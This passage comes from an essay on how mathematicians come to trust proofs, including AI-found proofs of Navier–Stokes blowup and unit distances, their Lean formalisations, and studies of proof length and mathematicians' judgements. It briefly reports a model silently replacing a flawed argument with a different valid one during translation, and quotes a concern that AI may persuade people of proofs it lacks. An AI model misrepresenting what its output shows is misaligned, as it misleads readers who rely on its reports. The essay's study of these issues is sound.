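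A correction to the official description adds another condition: in the version of the problem where space repeats periodically, the pressure must repeat too. Requiring more of a solution makes a theorem that solutions always exist stronger and harder to prove, but makes a theorem that in some case none exists weaker and easier to prove.

Formalisers also test definitions, much as programmers test code. Google DeepMind's file includes small results such as the fact that a constant flow has divergence 0. Sidharth Hariharan, who works on formalising sphere packing, told DeDeo and Duede that such tests usually catch bugs but are not foolproof. A definition can pass many tests and still fail on an unusual case that nobody thought to try.

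### OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof

The Clay problem asks whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can break down, and a proof of any one of four statements would settle it. Statement A says that smooth solutions always exist in unlimited space, and statement B says the same for periodic space. Statements C and D say that, in the same two settings, some smooth starting flow and smooth outside force have no smooth solution.

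On 8 September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* announced a proof of C and D. An unreleased model had found the proof about 88 hours after OpenAI launched its first agents. The group that succeeded had roughly 10,000 agents running at once. A different model, GPT-6 Astra, then took 17 hours to formalise and verify the proof in Lean. OpenAI said it did not intend to claim the prize.

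OpenAI's 166-page paper, *Finite Time Blowup for Navier–Stokes*, constructs a flow that starts at rest and reaches unlimited speed in finite time, although its energy stays bounded. The flow contains a vortex that spirals inwards and stretches as it shrinks. The hard part is making the fluid's own motion cause the breakdown, without an infinite push from outside. Several terms in the equations grow without limit, and they must cancel so precisely that the remaining force is smooth.

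OpenAI's *NavierStokesAndEuler*, the accompanying Lean code, lists statements C and D as its Navier–Stokes theorems and points readers to instructions for checking them with comparator. Its introduction says the code formalises "the results presented in" the paper. Read literally, this covers the theorems but not necessarily the paper's arguments for them.

On 6 October Bastounis and colleagues published their comparison of the paper with the code. They used a version of GPT-6 Astra to look for mismatches. It took about three minutes for each of their two main examples. Checking the examples by hand took much longer.

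### What differs at Lemma 8.6

Lemma 8.6 is about functions on a torus, which is a square whose opposite edges are treated as the same. Given a smooth function F with average value 0, let φ be the function whose rate of change in the direction (√2 − 1, 1) is F. The lemma limits how large φ and its derivatives can be.

We can write F as a sum of waves, one for each pair of whole numbers k = (k₁, k₂) other than (0, 0). Apart from a constant factor, we get φ by dividing each wave by (√2 − 1)k₁ + k₂. This number is never 0, but it can be small. For k = (12, −5) it is about −0.029, which makes the wave 34 times larger. For k = (29, −12) the wave becomes 82 times larger. An earlier bound in the paper limits this enlargement to at most a constant times |k|, the size of k.

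The smoothness of F compensates for the enlargement. If we have a limit on the first s derivatives of F, the wave for k is no larger than a constant divided by |k|ˢ. To control m derivatives of φ, we multiply each wave by |k|ᵐ for the derivatives and by |k| for the division, then add the results. The paper uses m + 4 derivatives of F, so each term is at most a constant times

|k|ᵐ × |k| × 1/|k|ᵐ⁺⁴ = 1/|k|³.

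The number of pairs at distance about r from (0, 0) grows in proportion to r, so the total behaves like the sum of r × 1/r³ = 1/r² over r = 1, 2, 3 and so on, which is finite.

The Lean code uses m + 5 derivatives and sums terms of size 1/|k|⁴. This sum is also finite, but the estimate is weaker because it requires more derivatives of F to reach the same conclusion. The calculation above supports the paper's stronger estimate, so the mismatch does not suggest an error in the paper. The formal proof is also unaffected, because a smooth function has derivatives of every order and Lean accepted the final theorem with the weaker estimate.

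The other example differs more. In Lemma 10.5 the paper shows that two solutions of the constructed problem must have the same velocity. One step bounds the effect of pressure on the difference between them. The paper's bound depends only on the size of that difference, while the Lean bound also depends on how steeply the difference varies in space. The paper cites a published theorem about the Riesz transform, while the Lean proof combines an easier fact about the transform with an inequality involving derivatives. A likely reason is that a paper can cite a theorem from the literature, but a formal proof can use that theorem only if it has been formally proved too.

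### What the study concluded and what happened next

Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code shows the theorem is correct, and they do not claim that the paper's proof is wrong. They conclude that the formalisation does not guarantee that the paper is correct, so the paper needs the same peer review as any other.

Their explanation is that a model translating a proof usually keeps revising its code until Lean accepts it. Lean checks whether the code proves the chosen statement, not whether it preserves the original reasoning. They tested this with the claim that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x ≥ −1. They gave GPT-6 Astra a false proof and asked for the same argument in Lean. The proof factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is wrong because at x = 0 it gives −1 instead of 1. The model returned a valid proof that used the correct factorisation, (x + 1)(x − 1)².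 Anyone who thought the successful check showed that the original proof was correct would have been misled.

The study's abstract goes further and says that such checking "may offer no confidence" in the informal argument. For the Navier–Stokes paper, that seems too strong. Knowing that the theorem is true rules out any mistake that would have made the conclusion false. If a lemma's formal statement matches the paper's, that lemma is also true, even if the two proofs differ.

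OpenAI responded that its models may have produced two distinct proofs, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen told the newspaper that he thinks the code contains a solution to the problem, but not the one in the paper. If both are right, OpenAI released a paper whose proof no program has checked, along with a checked proof that hardly anyone will read.

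Specialists were still reviewing the paper in late September. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* says they also had to confirm that the Lean statement matched the mathematical claim. The Clay Mathematics Institute said on 11 September that the problem "has apparently been settled", but left formal evaluation to a process it called deliberately unhurried. Mathematicians interviewed for NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) believed the proof was technically correct but found the paper very hard to read. No one has publicly identified a fatal error in it.

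There is also some doubt about whether the official problem is the right one. Most people who talk about the Navier–Stokes problem mean the case with no outside force, but OpenAI's result requires such a force. Howlett, in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?*, says the proof seems eligible for the prize, but only through "a controversial loophole". A Lean statement can match the official wording exactly without answering the question many mathematicians wanted answered.

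On 20 November Levent Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster announced a breakdown with no outside force. This result is stronger because statement C allows any suitable force, including zero. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems faster than they can* (2026) reported that their 79-page paper depends on a numerical certificate they had not yet released. Nobody outside the team had checked the claim. If it holds, it will be another reason to believe that breakdown is possible, but it will not show that OpenAI's paper is correct.

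### When a formal proof supports an informal one

Many philosophers and mathematicians hold that an informal proof is correct if a corresponding formal proof exists. DeDeo and Duede point out that almost nobody has explained what "corresponding" means.

On what they call the thin reading, any formal proof of a theorem is enough to verify an informal proof of it. They object that this tests theorems and not proofs. Suppose mathematicians already trust a clumsy proof and then find an elegant one that they are unsure about. The mathematicians would learn nothing new from a formal proof of the theorem, since they already knew it was true. They wanted to know whether the elegant argument works.

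A flawed version of Euclid's proof that there is no largest prime illustrates the problem. Suppose N is the largest prime, and let M be the product of all the numbers up to N, plus one. The flawed proof concludes that M is a larger prime because no number from 2 to N divides it. This last step is wrong, since for N = 5, M is 121, which is 11 × 11. It follows only that M has a prime factor larger than N. Lean can easily prove Euclid's theorem, but that does not make the flawed proof correct.

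DeDeo and Duede therefore prefer a thick reading, on which the formal statement must adequately represent the informal theorem and the formal proof must track the steps of the informal one. The formal proof can split up or reorder steps, as long as it keeps the same ideas and the same pattern of dependence. DeDeo and Duede describe three kinds of evidence that a formal proof tracks the informal one, and the Navier–Stokes case tests each kind.

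**Structural evidence** comes from comparing the two proofs. They match fairly well at Lemma 8.6, where both divide the waves and add up the results, and differ only in how many derivatives they use. Bastounis and colleagues call this a mistranslation, which is fair if the aim is to certify the paper's exact estimate but harsh as a description of the argument. The match is much weaker in the pressure step, where the proofs share a goal and an overall plan but use different tools.

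**Causal evidence** comes from knowing how the formal proof was produced. If a person wrote each formal step by following a particular step in the paper, that is a reason to think the arguments agree. OpenAI's agents finished their solution before Astra formalised it, but this does not show which steps Astra followed. A model that keeps revising until Lean accepts its code can depart from the source's argument whenever a different one is easier. OpenAI's suggestion that there are two distinct proofs weakens the causal evidence further.

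**Explanatory evidence** comes from one proof helping people understand the other, for example by filling in a gap. The comparison at Lemma 8.6 helps a little, by showing that the main theorem does not depend on getting the number of derivatives as low as possible. But Javier Gómez-Serrano, a mathematician at Brown University, told NPR that the paper "doesn't teach us much" yet, and there is little sign so far that the Lean code has made the paper easier to follow.

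All three kinds of evidence are weak or mixed for the proof as a whole. DeDeo and Duede's view that belief in a match between the formal and informal proofs can only be inductive seems right about the reasoning between one claim and the next. But formalisers can move some of that reasoning into explicit statements, and DeDeo and Duede think they already do. The informal proof of the polynomial Freiman–Ruzsa conjecture, a result about sets of numbers and how they add, has 17 labelled theorems, lemmas and similar statements. Its Lean version has at least 910 declarations, each with a statement of what it defines or proves.

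A formaliser could use this to certify a paper claim by claim. The Lean code would state each numbered claim as a theorem, and readers would compare the two versions. If they all matched, every numbered claim would be true, even if the formal proof differed from the paper's and some of the paper's informal steps were invalid. OpenAI's code fails this test at Lemma 8.6, because the Lean theorem is weaker than the paper's. Someone who only wants to know whether statement C is true can ignore that failure, but someone who wants to use the paper's version of the lemma in another proof cannot rely on the code for it.

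### Why the definitions still have to be readable

For some results, people have already settled for checking only the statement. In October OpenAI announced a proof that Yang–Mills theory, a framework used in particle physics, has a sound mathematical basis. This is half of another Clay problem. On 10 November a committee of five outside physicists said it was satisfied, according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*. The physicists had checked that the roughly million-line Lean code corresponded to the problem. They said "we do not claim to fully understand" the 1,147-page informal proof, which was still private.

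If the kernel is sound, the committee's approach is a reasonable way to decide whether the theorem is true. But it makes the result depend on how well a few people understood the statement and the definitions behind it. The kernel rejects a proof that contains a mistake, but a mistake in a definition may leave every later step valid and can even make the theorem easier to prove, as the Goldbach example showed. As with kernel bugs, an automated search is more likely than a person to find such a proof.

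The reader therefore has to trace each definition back to ones that people have already examined. For the Riemann hypothesis, this means comparing the theorem at the end of 17 million lines of code with the short statement in Mathlib. A new field may have no such statement, so experts have to read the definitions themselves. They can do this only if the author uses standard definitions where possible and explains the purpose of each unusual condition.

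In the Goldbach example, the author could have written `Odd (n / 2)` instead of a condition about remainders on division by 4. Once the typing error is corrected, the two are equivalent in Lean for even numbers, and the kernel can check either one. But a reader can see at once that `Odd (n / 2)` is what the author meant, and it has no remainder to mistype.

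## Why shorter proofs are easier to believe

A short condition such as `Odd (n / 2)` is easy to trust, and most people would also rather rely on a two-page proof than a 200-page one. This makes sense for human readers, because each extra step is another chance to make a mistake. But a proof can be short in one respect and long in another, and the risk of a mistake depends on who or what checks it.

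### Ways to measure a proof

*How Far Apart Are Two Proofs?* (Nikolaou, 2026) reports that David Hilbert drafted a problem asking for criteria of simplicity in proofs, but left it out of the list of problems he presented in 1900. Mathematicians still have no agreed measure of simplicity. They can count a proof's symbols, steps or cases, or ask how much a reader has to keep in mind at once.

Nikolaou compared five formal proofs that there are infinitely many primes. Three are versions of Euclid's argument, which uses a prime factor of a product plus one. Christian Goldbach's proof uses the numbers 3, 5, 17, 257 and so on, where each number after the first is 2 more than the product of the earlier ones. No two of these numbers share a prime factor, so each contributes a new prime. Hillel Furstenberg's 1955 proof uses topology. In the table, size is the number of nodes when the proof is drawn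 as a tree.

| Proof | Size | Library lemmas cited | Results it depends on, directly or indirectly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euclid | 74 | 5 | 13 |
| Euclid, with part of the argument as a separate lemma | 94 | 5 | 13 |
| Euclid, with one step spelled out | 119 | 7 | 15 |
| Goldbach | 92 | 6 | 17 |
| Furstenberg | 101 | 10 | 23 |

Euclid's proof with one step spelled out is the most complicated by size, although spelling out a step usually makes a proof easier to check. Furstenberg's is the most complicated when measured by the number of results it depends on. Moving part of Euclid's argument into a lemma adds 20 nodes but leaves the other two counts unchanged.

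The number of cases can also be a misleading measure of how hard a proof is to check. Cutting the four-colour proof to 633 configurations did not make it readable, because checking a single configuration by hand can take years. If each case took only one line, a patient reader could check all 633 in a day.

Researchers in proof complexity, the study of how long proofs have to be, also count how many statements must stay available at once. Using less memory can make a proof longer, because a reader who has forgotten a lemma must prove it again. The proof that 65,537 is prime involves squaring a number 15 times, but the reader needs only the latest remainder at each step. Kempe's argument for a point with five neighbours takes only a few sentences, but the reader must track two overlapping chains at the same time, which is where his mistake went unnoticed.

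### How small errors add up

In his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), David Hume argued that the rules of mathematics may be certain, but the people who apply them are not, so that even a demonstration gives only probability. Viteri and DeDeo (2020), in *Explosive Proofs of Mathematical Truths*, trace a modern calculation back to him. Suppose a reader judges each step correctly with probability 0.999, and errors in different steps are independent. The probability that every step is right is then

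- 0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.90 for 100 steps,
- 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37 for 1,000 steps,
- 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.007 for 5,000 steps.

If each step of a proof independently has a 0.1% chance of being wrong, a proof longer than about 700 steps is more likely than not to contain an error. Avigad (2020), in *Reliability of mathematical inference*, uses an error rate of 1% per step, at which the probability that a proof has no errors falls to 37% after 100 steps and below 2% after 400. He points out that a short paper can contain hundreds of inferences, and that deriving even a simple fact about numbers from the axioms of set theory can take thousands.

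Both error rates are only illustrations. *Mathematical mistake/error-rates limit our understanding of rare risks* notes that there is little beyond anecdote on how often published proofs are wrong. But any fixed error rate creates the same problem, because the probability of a perfect proof shrinks exponentially with length. If belief depended only on that probability, hardly any theorem with a long proof would deserve it. Yet Avigad writes that people who formalise published mathematics sometimes find minor errors and omissions, but rarely anything that casts doubt on whether the theorem can be formalised.

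### Why long proofs do better than the calculation predicts

Avigad holds that an informal proof is correct if it can be turned into a formal one. He therefore has to explain how fallible readers can tell that a long chain of formal steps exists when a single bad step would break it. He answers that mathematicians make their work robust, for example by dividing an argument into parts and approaching the same fact from several directions.

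The first of these, modularity, is the subject of Avigad's essay *Modularity in mathematics* (2017). A system is modular if it consists of smaller systems that interact only in limited ways. A lemma is a module in this sense, because the rest of the proof depends only on its statement, not on how it was proved.

Dividing a proof into lemmas helps only if the lemmas are tested separately. Without such tests, a lemma of 50 steps is entirely right with probability 0.999⁵⁰ ≈ 0.951, and 20 such lemmas are all right with probability 0.951²⁰ ≈ 0.37, the same as for the undivided proof. Mathematicians can test a lemma by trying it on examples, comparing it with known results and using it in other proofs. If these tests expose nine out of ten faulty lemmas, and the author repairs those, the probability that the whole proof is right rises to about 0.91.

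Important claims in mathematics usually have more than one argument behind them, which also makes them easier to trust. The calculation above leaves this out because it treats a proof as a single chain. An argument of 100 steps has about a 9.5% chance of containing an error. If two such arguments lead to the same claim and their errors are independent, the chance that both are faulty is less than 1%.

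Many errors can also be repaired. None of the 800 mistakes in Appel and Haken's handwritten pages was fatal. If one error in 20 cannot be repaired, a proof with 1,000 steps and the same error rate as before has a probability of about 0.95 of containing no irreparable errors, although its probability of containing no errors at all is still 0.37. This partly justifies the common view that small errors are fixable.

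These points leave open what makes an informal proof correct. Larvor (2022), in *On the unreasonable reliability of mathematical inference*, accepts much of what Avigad observes about mathematical practice but denies that these observations count against critics of Avigad's view. This seems fair, because testing a lemma on examples makes errors less likely whether or not correctness means that a formal proof exists.

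### When belief runs in both directions

Viteri and DeDeo explain confidence in long proofs by how the claims are connected. A claim usually supports several later claims, and a reader who finds those plausible becomes more confident in the claim itself. For example, *Principia Mathematica*, Whitehead and Russell's attempt to derive mathematics from logic, includes a proof that 1 + 1 = 2. Readers already believed that 1 + 1 = 2, so the proof gives them a reason to trust the axioms. Reasoning from a plausible consequence back to its source is called abduction.

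Viteri and DeDeo modelled this on 48 formal proofs in Coq, including proofs of the Pythagorean theorem, the four-colour theorem and Gödel's first incompleteness theorem. A program turned each proof into a network with one node for each distinct claim and a link wherever one claim uses another. Most networks had more than 10,000 nodes. They added four much smaller networks from texts by Euclid, Apollonius, Spinoza and Andrew Wiles, recording only the references each author made explicitly.

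In the simulation, every claim is either believed or disbelieved at any moment. The program revisits the claims repeatedly, and each one tends to switch to match its neighbours, which are the claims it depends on and those that depend on it. At an error rate of 1%, one believed neighbour multiplies the odds in favour of a claim by 99. The reader starts with a mild bias towards belief, set at 75% in the main examples. The degree of belief in a claim is the share of time it is believed.

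The results depend on the number of routes between claims. Influence fades with each step along any one route, but if it halves at each step while the number of routes doubles, the total influence stays the same at any distance. Below a certain error rate, belief therefore spreads through the whole network, and confidence jumps instead of rising gradually. In the theorems that Viteri and DeDeo plotted, the jump happened at an error rate of around 10%. With a 1% error rate, most of the final theorems reached a degree of belief above 99%.

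In this model, a longer proof can be easier to believe than a shorter one. The network for Gödel's theorem, with nearly 29,000 nodes, reaches a degree of belief above 0.999, while the network for the induction principle, with 40 nodes, reaches 0.955. The network from Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has 142 nodes and reaches 0.941. Viteri and DeDeo say its connections are weaker partly because texts written for people don't cite common lemmas every time they use them. Omitting these references shortens a proof but also hides some of the connections that support belief.

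The model also reproduces some benefits of modularity. Claims within a module are closely linked, so a reader can become confident in one part of a proof while still doubting another. However, too much trust in plausible conclusions can weaken belief in the proof. If abduction outweighs deduction, doubts about the conclusion spread back through the network, even when the axioms are good.

The model is at best a suggestive description of how mathematicians come to believe proofs. Nobody reads all 12,407 nodes of the four-colour network, and many nodes in such networks stand for objects such as the number 2, which a reader would not count as claims. Viteri and DeDeo also had no collection of invalid proofs for comparison, and they warn that a faulty theorem with plausible consequences could make people just as certain. People may believe a claim's neighbours only because they believe the claim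 itself, in which case those neighbours support it less than they appear to. The model offers a possible reason why long proofs feel certain, but that feeling needs an outside check, because Voevodsky believed a theorem for 15 years after someone had refuted it.

### When a machine has checked every step

The Riemann hypothesis proof is 17 million lines long, which Understanding AI describes as probably more than all the Lean code people had ever written. To have a 99% chance of judging every line correctly, a human reader would have to misjudge no more than about one line in 1.7 billion on average.

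Errors don't accumulate this way when a kernel checks the proof, because it applies the same code to every line. If the proof triggers no fault in the kernel or the machine running it, every step is valid. If it does trigger one, a single bad step may be enough to prove anything. The main risk therefore comes from a small number of faults that affect the whole proof, and doubling the number of ordinary steps does not come close to doubling that risk.

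Length still matters slightly, since a long proof may use more of the kernel's features and gives the hardware more time to fail. But the bugs of 2026 show that length is a poor guide to soundness. Kiran Gopinathan's proof of a contradiction in Lean was short because he had removed everything that wasn't needed to exploit the bug. A short formal proof from a stranger can deserve more suspicion than a long one written in good faith.

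*Why Do We Believe Theorems?* grants that a formal proof would increase confidence if it were reasonably short and someone wrote it out, but denies that the mere possibility of such a proof does so. The second point still holds, but with fast checkers a "reasonably short" proof can now be millions of lines long.

Hume's argument still applies to whatever people have to read. If a theorem rests on 100 new definitions and a reader judges each one correctly with probability 0.999, the chance of misjudging at least one is about 10%. Once a machine has verified the proof, a short statement built from familiar definitions matters much more than a short proof.

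### Two short proofs that machines found

The Robbins conjecture concerns Boolean algebra, the algebra of "or" and "not". If x + y means "x or y" and n(x) means "not x", then

n(n(x + y) + n(x + n(y))) = x.

The equation holds in logic. If x is true, both inner expressions are false, so the whole left side is true. If x is false, one of the inner expressions is true whatever the value of y, so the left side is false. In the 1930s Herbert Robbins asked whether every law of Boolean algebra follows from this equation together with the rules that terms can be reordered and regrouped.

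William McCune's program EQP found a proof in October 1996 after searching for about eight days. Other mathematicians had already shown that a simpler condition was enough, and EQP derived such a condition in fewer than 20 equations. Each equation follows from earlier ones by substitution. Some are long and nested, and finding the right substitution takes effort, but a person can check the whole proof by hand. Mathematicians accepted it without a panel of experts and before anyone had rewritten it to be easier to read. Bernd Dahn published a revised version for human readers in 1998, and Louis Kauffman later wrote one in a graphical notation.

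In 1946, Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly distance 1 apart, a question known as the planar unit distance problem. In an example from Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet*, nine points in a line give eight such pairs, while a three-by-three grid gives 12.

A large grid can have more pairs of points at distance 1 if its spacing is less than 1. In a grid of whole-number coordinates, a point well inside the grid has four neighbours at distance 1 but 12 at distance 5, because 25 = 0² + 5² = 3² + 4². Shrinking the grid by a factor of 5 turns those into unit distances. With a better choice of spacing, Erdős made the number of unit-distance pairs grow slightly faster than n, the number of points. He conjectured that for any fixed ε > 0, no arrangement of n points has as many as n¹⁺ᵋ such pairs once n is large enough.

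OpenAI (2026) announced on 20 May that one of its models had disproved the conjecture. The construction replaces the grid with a lattice in a high-dimensional space, then projects part of it onto the plane. It uses a large set of steps between lattice points that all have length 1 after the projection. As the number of dimensions grows, the numbers of points and steps both grow exponentially. The number of steps is then at least a fixed power of the number of points, which the conjecture ruled out.

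In *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026), nine mathematicians explained and simplified the model's proof. The model had used many primes, but Will Sawin noticed that one was enough. The simplified proof takes only a few pages. In its worked example, the number of pairs at unit distance among n points grows like n to the power 1 + 6 × 10⁻³⁸, which is enough to disprove the conjecture. Sawin later raised the exponent to 1.014.

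Those few pages assume a graduate course in algebraic number theory and cite older theorems. *Beyond the Library* (2026) reports a Lean version of 14,831 lines and compares it with another of about 33,000. Both assume the same two results from earlier work, so the difference in length comes mostly from how the proofs were written.

Gowers, one of the nine, suggests measuring a proof's difficulty by the length of the shortest series of hints that would let an expert reconstruct it. This fits the case better than page counts. An expert could guess short hints by trying all the possibilities, so he also counts the work of searching. With a hint of k binary digits, the total work is 2ᵏ plus the time needed to finish the proof. For the unit distance problem, one digit might stand for "look for a counterexample". A later hint would be to use number systems of increasing degree while keeping the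 size of the primes fixed. Gowers guesses that the full series would be fairly short. By this measure, the same proof can be simple for a number theorist and very hard for a geometer.

### Length, rewriting and endorsement

The unit distance proof became convincing partly because it was short, but editors had also improved it and well-known experts had approved it. These advantages came at almost the same time, so it is hard to say how much each contributed.

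Victor Wang, another of the nine, wrote that having a complete argument in a few pages made verification fairly smooth, and that people might have been less willing to check the details if it had been a bit longer. So besides having fewer places for an error, which is the advantage in Hume's calculation, a short proof attracts more people who are willing to look for one.

The nine mathematicians' rewriting may not have been needed for the proof to be accepted. Thomas Bloom says the original AI proof was completely valid, though people improved it significantly. Daniel Litt, whom OpenAI had asked to check the result, quickly convinced himself that it was correct, and Arul Shankar found OpenAI's version quite well written. But that version had already been edited. The model had produced hundreds of pages while working on the problem, according to Scientific American, and no outside expert had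 seen its original output. So we don't know how these readers would have reacted to an unedited proof.

Rewriting a proof can also provide further evidence for the theorem. When Sawin replaced many primes with one, he had to understand why the original construction worked, and he produced a second, slightly different argument for the same theorem. Correcting only the prose would not have produced a second argument.

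Endorsement matters most to people who cannot check the proof themselves. Gowers wrote that he lacked the background to assess the proof in detail but would have recommended a human-written version to the *Annals of Mathematics* without hesitation. He was relying partly on colleagues who understood the number theory. Hume likewise observed that mathematicians of his day became more confident in a proof when they reread it, and more so when others approved of it. Melanie Matchett Wood warns in Alon and colleagues that it may often be easier for AI systems to persuade people that they have a proof than to produce a correct one. Approval is useful evidence only if the people giving it have done some checking or rely on others who have.

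Mathematicians accepted the short Robbins proof before Dahn and Kauffman rewrote it, so a proof doesn't need an attractive presentation when readers can check every equation. Michael Atiyah was famous, and his claimed proof of the Riemann hypothesis was only about five pages long, but his colleagues did not accept it. More than a century earlier, mathematicians had accepted Kempe's short proof, which was wrong. Shortness is a good reason to prefer a proof because it makes checking easier, but this helps readers only if somebody checks the step that matters.

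### Short proofs that explain little

A short proof can be easy to verify and still give little idea of why the theorem is true. Algebra has many examples. A ring is a system with addition and multiplication in which, as with matrices, xy and yx may differ. If x³ = x for every element x of a ring, then xy = yx for all x and y. By the 1980s programs could prove this by manipulating equations, and Mark Stickel published one such proof in 1984. People have found a very short proof in the same style:

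1. If ab = 0, then ba = (ba)³ = b(ab)(ab)a = 0.
2. Let e = x². Then e² = x⁴ = x² = e, so e(y − ey) = 0. By step 1, (y − ey)e = 0, which means ye = eye. The same argument with the sides exchanged gives ey = eye. So every square commutes with every element.
3. Squares can therefore move freely through a product, and xy = (xy)³ = x(yx)²y = (yx)²xy = yxyx²y = x²yxy² = x²y³x = x²yx = yx³ = yx.

Anyone who knows the rules can confirm each equality. The second step gives some insight because it shows that squares behave unusually well. But the last line looks like a lucky series of rearrangements, and it is hard to see how anyone would have thought of it or whether it would work for x⁵ = x.

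A longer argument explains the result much better. In arithmetic modulo 3, where we keep only the remainder on division by 3, the elements are 0, 1 and 2, and each equals its own cube because 2³ = 8 leaves remainder 2. The same is true modulo 2 but false modulo 5, where 2³ leaves remainder 3. Every ring whose elements all satisfy x³ = x sits inside a collection of copies of arithmetic modulo 2 and modulo 3, with calculations done separately in each copy. Multiplication commutes in every copy, so it commutes in the ring. Proving this from scratch takes a lot of theory, which Nathan Jacobson developed in the 1940s and which also covers xⁿ = x for every n greater than 1.

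The three-step proof is better for someone who only wants to be sure the theorem is true, because there is so little to check, but the longer one is better for learning what such rings are like.

### Whether a short proof has to exist

Some theorems have no short proof in a given formal system. If the system contains basic arithmetic, then for any computable limit on proof length, such as a million times the square of the statement's length, some theorem's shortest proof exceeds the limit. Otherwise, a program could decide whether any statement was a theorem by trying every possible proof up to that length. Such a program would also solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

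According to Nikolaou's summary of Gödel's 1936 speed-up theorem, a statement's shortest proof in one system and its shortest proof in a stronger system can differ in length by any computable function. A standard example uses a consistent system T and the sentence "This sentence has no proof in T with fewer than a trillion symbols."

1. Suppose T had such a proof. T could also verify that the proof exists, which would disprove the sentence, so T would contradict itself.
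2. Since T is consistent, there is no such proof, and the sentence is true.
3. T can prove the sentence by examining every string of fewer than a trillion symbols. Any proof in T must have at least a trillion symbols, because otherwise the sentence would be false.
4. If we add the axiom that T is consistent, steps 1 and 2 become a short proof.

The theorem shows that a new axiom can shorten some proofs enormously, but not that the four-colour theorem, or any other theorem people care about, lacks a short proof in ordinary mathematics. The sentence above was designed so that all its proofs in T are long. Harvey Friedman later found less artificial examples about finite trees, but most mathematicians never encounter one in their work.

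In 1985 Armin Haken, a son of Wolfgang Haken, proved a limit on a specific method. The pigeonhole principle says that n + 1 pigeons cannot each have their own hole if there are only n holes. To test it with a SAT solver, we write the opposite as a list of simple conditions, which say that each pigeon is in at least one hole and that no two pigeons share a hole. For 11 pigeons and 10 holes, there are 11 conditions of the first kind and 550 of the second.

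Resolution combines two such conditions to produce a third. For example, "pigeon 1 is in hole 1 or hole 2" and "pigeon 1 is not in hole 1 or pigeon 2 is not in hole 1" together give "pigeon 1 is in hole 2 or pigeon 2 is not in hole 1". Haken proved that the number of steps needed to reach a contradiction this way grows exponentially with n.

A person can prove the pigeonhole principle in one sentence: if each hole contains at most one pigeon, n holes contain at most n pigeons. This argument relies on counting, which resolution cannot express directly. If we allow a resolution proof to introduce new symbols as abbreviations, the principle has proofs whose length grows only like a power of n. So a proof may be enormous only because the method is weak. We cannot tell from the 200-terabyte proof for the Pythagorean triples problem how short a proof could be with better ideas.

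Haken's result does not apply to every proof system. Nobody knows whether some system has short proofs of all true statements of this simple logical kind, where "short" means no longer than some fixed power of the statement's length. Most researchers expect that none does, but proving this would settle a major open problem in computer science.

We can't tell from these results whether a particular famous theorem has a short proof that people have missed. Litt notes in Alon and colleagues that short, clever solutions to well-known problems have been rare, although he expects more now that AI systems are searching for them. For almost 80 years, most specialists thought Erdős was right about unit distances. Wood believes the experts who studied OpenAI's proof would have found a counterexample if they had spent a similar amount of time looking for one. If she is right, decades without a short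 solution may mean only that few people tried the right approach.

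## What experiments and surveys show about mathematicians' judgements

The unit distance proof was short, edited and endorsed by experts, so we can't tell from it which of these advantages persuaded people. Researchers can change one advantage in an experiment and hold the others fixed. They have done this mostly with short proofs written by people, and have also surveyed mathematicians about how they read proofs. Some results concern belief in a statement or in a given proof of it, and others concern acceptance or understanding.

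### Whether an argument is a valid proof

In *On mathematicians' different standards when evaluating elementary proofs*, Inglis, Mejia-Ramos and colleagues (2013) asked 109 research-active mathematicians whether a purported proof in undergraduate calculus was valid, and their answers differed substantially. Applied mathematicians accepted the proof more often than pure mathematicians did, and people who rejected it were more confident than people who accepted it.

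To test whether the people who accepted the proof had overlooked a flaw, the researchers showed them a reason that other mathematicians had given for rejecting it. Most kept their original verdict, so oversight can't explain much of the disagreement. They may have thought that any competent reader could fill the gap. Inglis and colleagues conclude that contemporary mathematicians do not share a single standard of validity. That conclusion is broad for a study of one argument, which may have been an unusually borderline case.

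A later study suggests that the disagreement has limits. *On mathematicians' disagreements on what constitutes a proof* (Weber and Czocher, 2019) asked 94 mathematicians whether each of five arguments qualified as a proof. There was a strong consensus that the typical arguments, which used standard methods, were valid. The mathematicians disagreed about a visual argument and a computer-assisted one, but they regarded both as atypical and knew that many colleagues might not share their verdict.

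Both studies measured whether readers count an argument as a valid proof, but a mathematician can deny that a computer-assisted argument is a proof and still be sure that its conclusion is true. Weber and Czocher also used only one computer-assisted argument, which presumably differed from the other four in more than its use of a computer. Their result shows that computer assistance was still controversial more than forty years after Appel and Haken's proof, but it doesn't show how much the use of a computer lowered anyone's confidence.

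### What an author's name adds

In 2009 Matthew Inglis and Juan Pablo Mejia-Ramos asked 190 research-active mathematicians to rate how persuasive they found an argument, from 0 to 100. Half learned that it came from a textbook by the well-known mathematician J. E. Littlewood, and the other half saw no name. The group that saw Littlewood's name gave ratings more than 17 points higher on average. Weber, Inglis and Mejia-Ramos report in *How mathematicians obtain conviction* that a second study found the same effect.

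The argument made a claim plausible without proving it. When the researchers used deductive proofs instead, the effect of the name disappeared. They suspected this was because the proofs were fairly simple. If so, a name adds little when readers can easily check every step, and might add more as checking gets harder. The experiment did not include a proof hard enough to test this, though readers most need other evidence when a proof is hard to check.

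An author's reputation may also affect how long a reader works on a strange step before giving up on it. In interviews, Keith Weber asked eight mathematicians to judge eight purported proofs, and then asked whether the author would influence how they read a proof. Six said yes. One said he would work hard to justify every step in a proof by a mathematician friend, but was less inclined to work through odd-looking steps in a student's proof. Readers might treat an AI system's proof either way, depending on what they think of the system.

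Mejia-Ramos and Weber asked 54 mathematicians with refereeing experience whether it was "not uncommon" for them to be very confident that a submitted proof was correct because a trusted, authoritative source had written it. Of these referees, 39% agreed and 41% disagreed. These are self-reports of confidence in a proof's correctness, and people may not know, or may not want to admit, how much a name sways them.

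### How mathematicians read published proofs

Mejia-Ramos and Weber also surveyed 118 research-active mathematicians about proofs that had already appeared in print.

| Statement | Agreed | Disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| It is not uncommon for me to believe a proof is correct because an academic journal published it | 72% | 12% |
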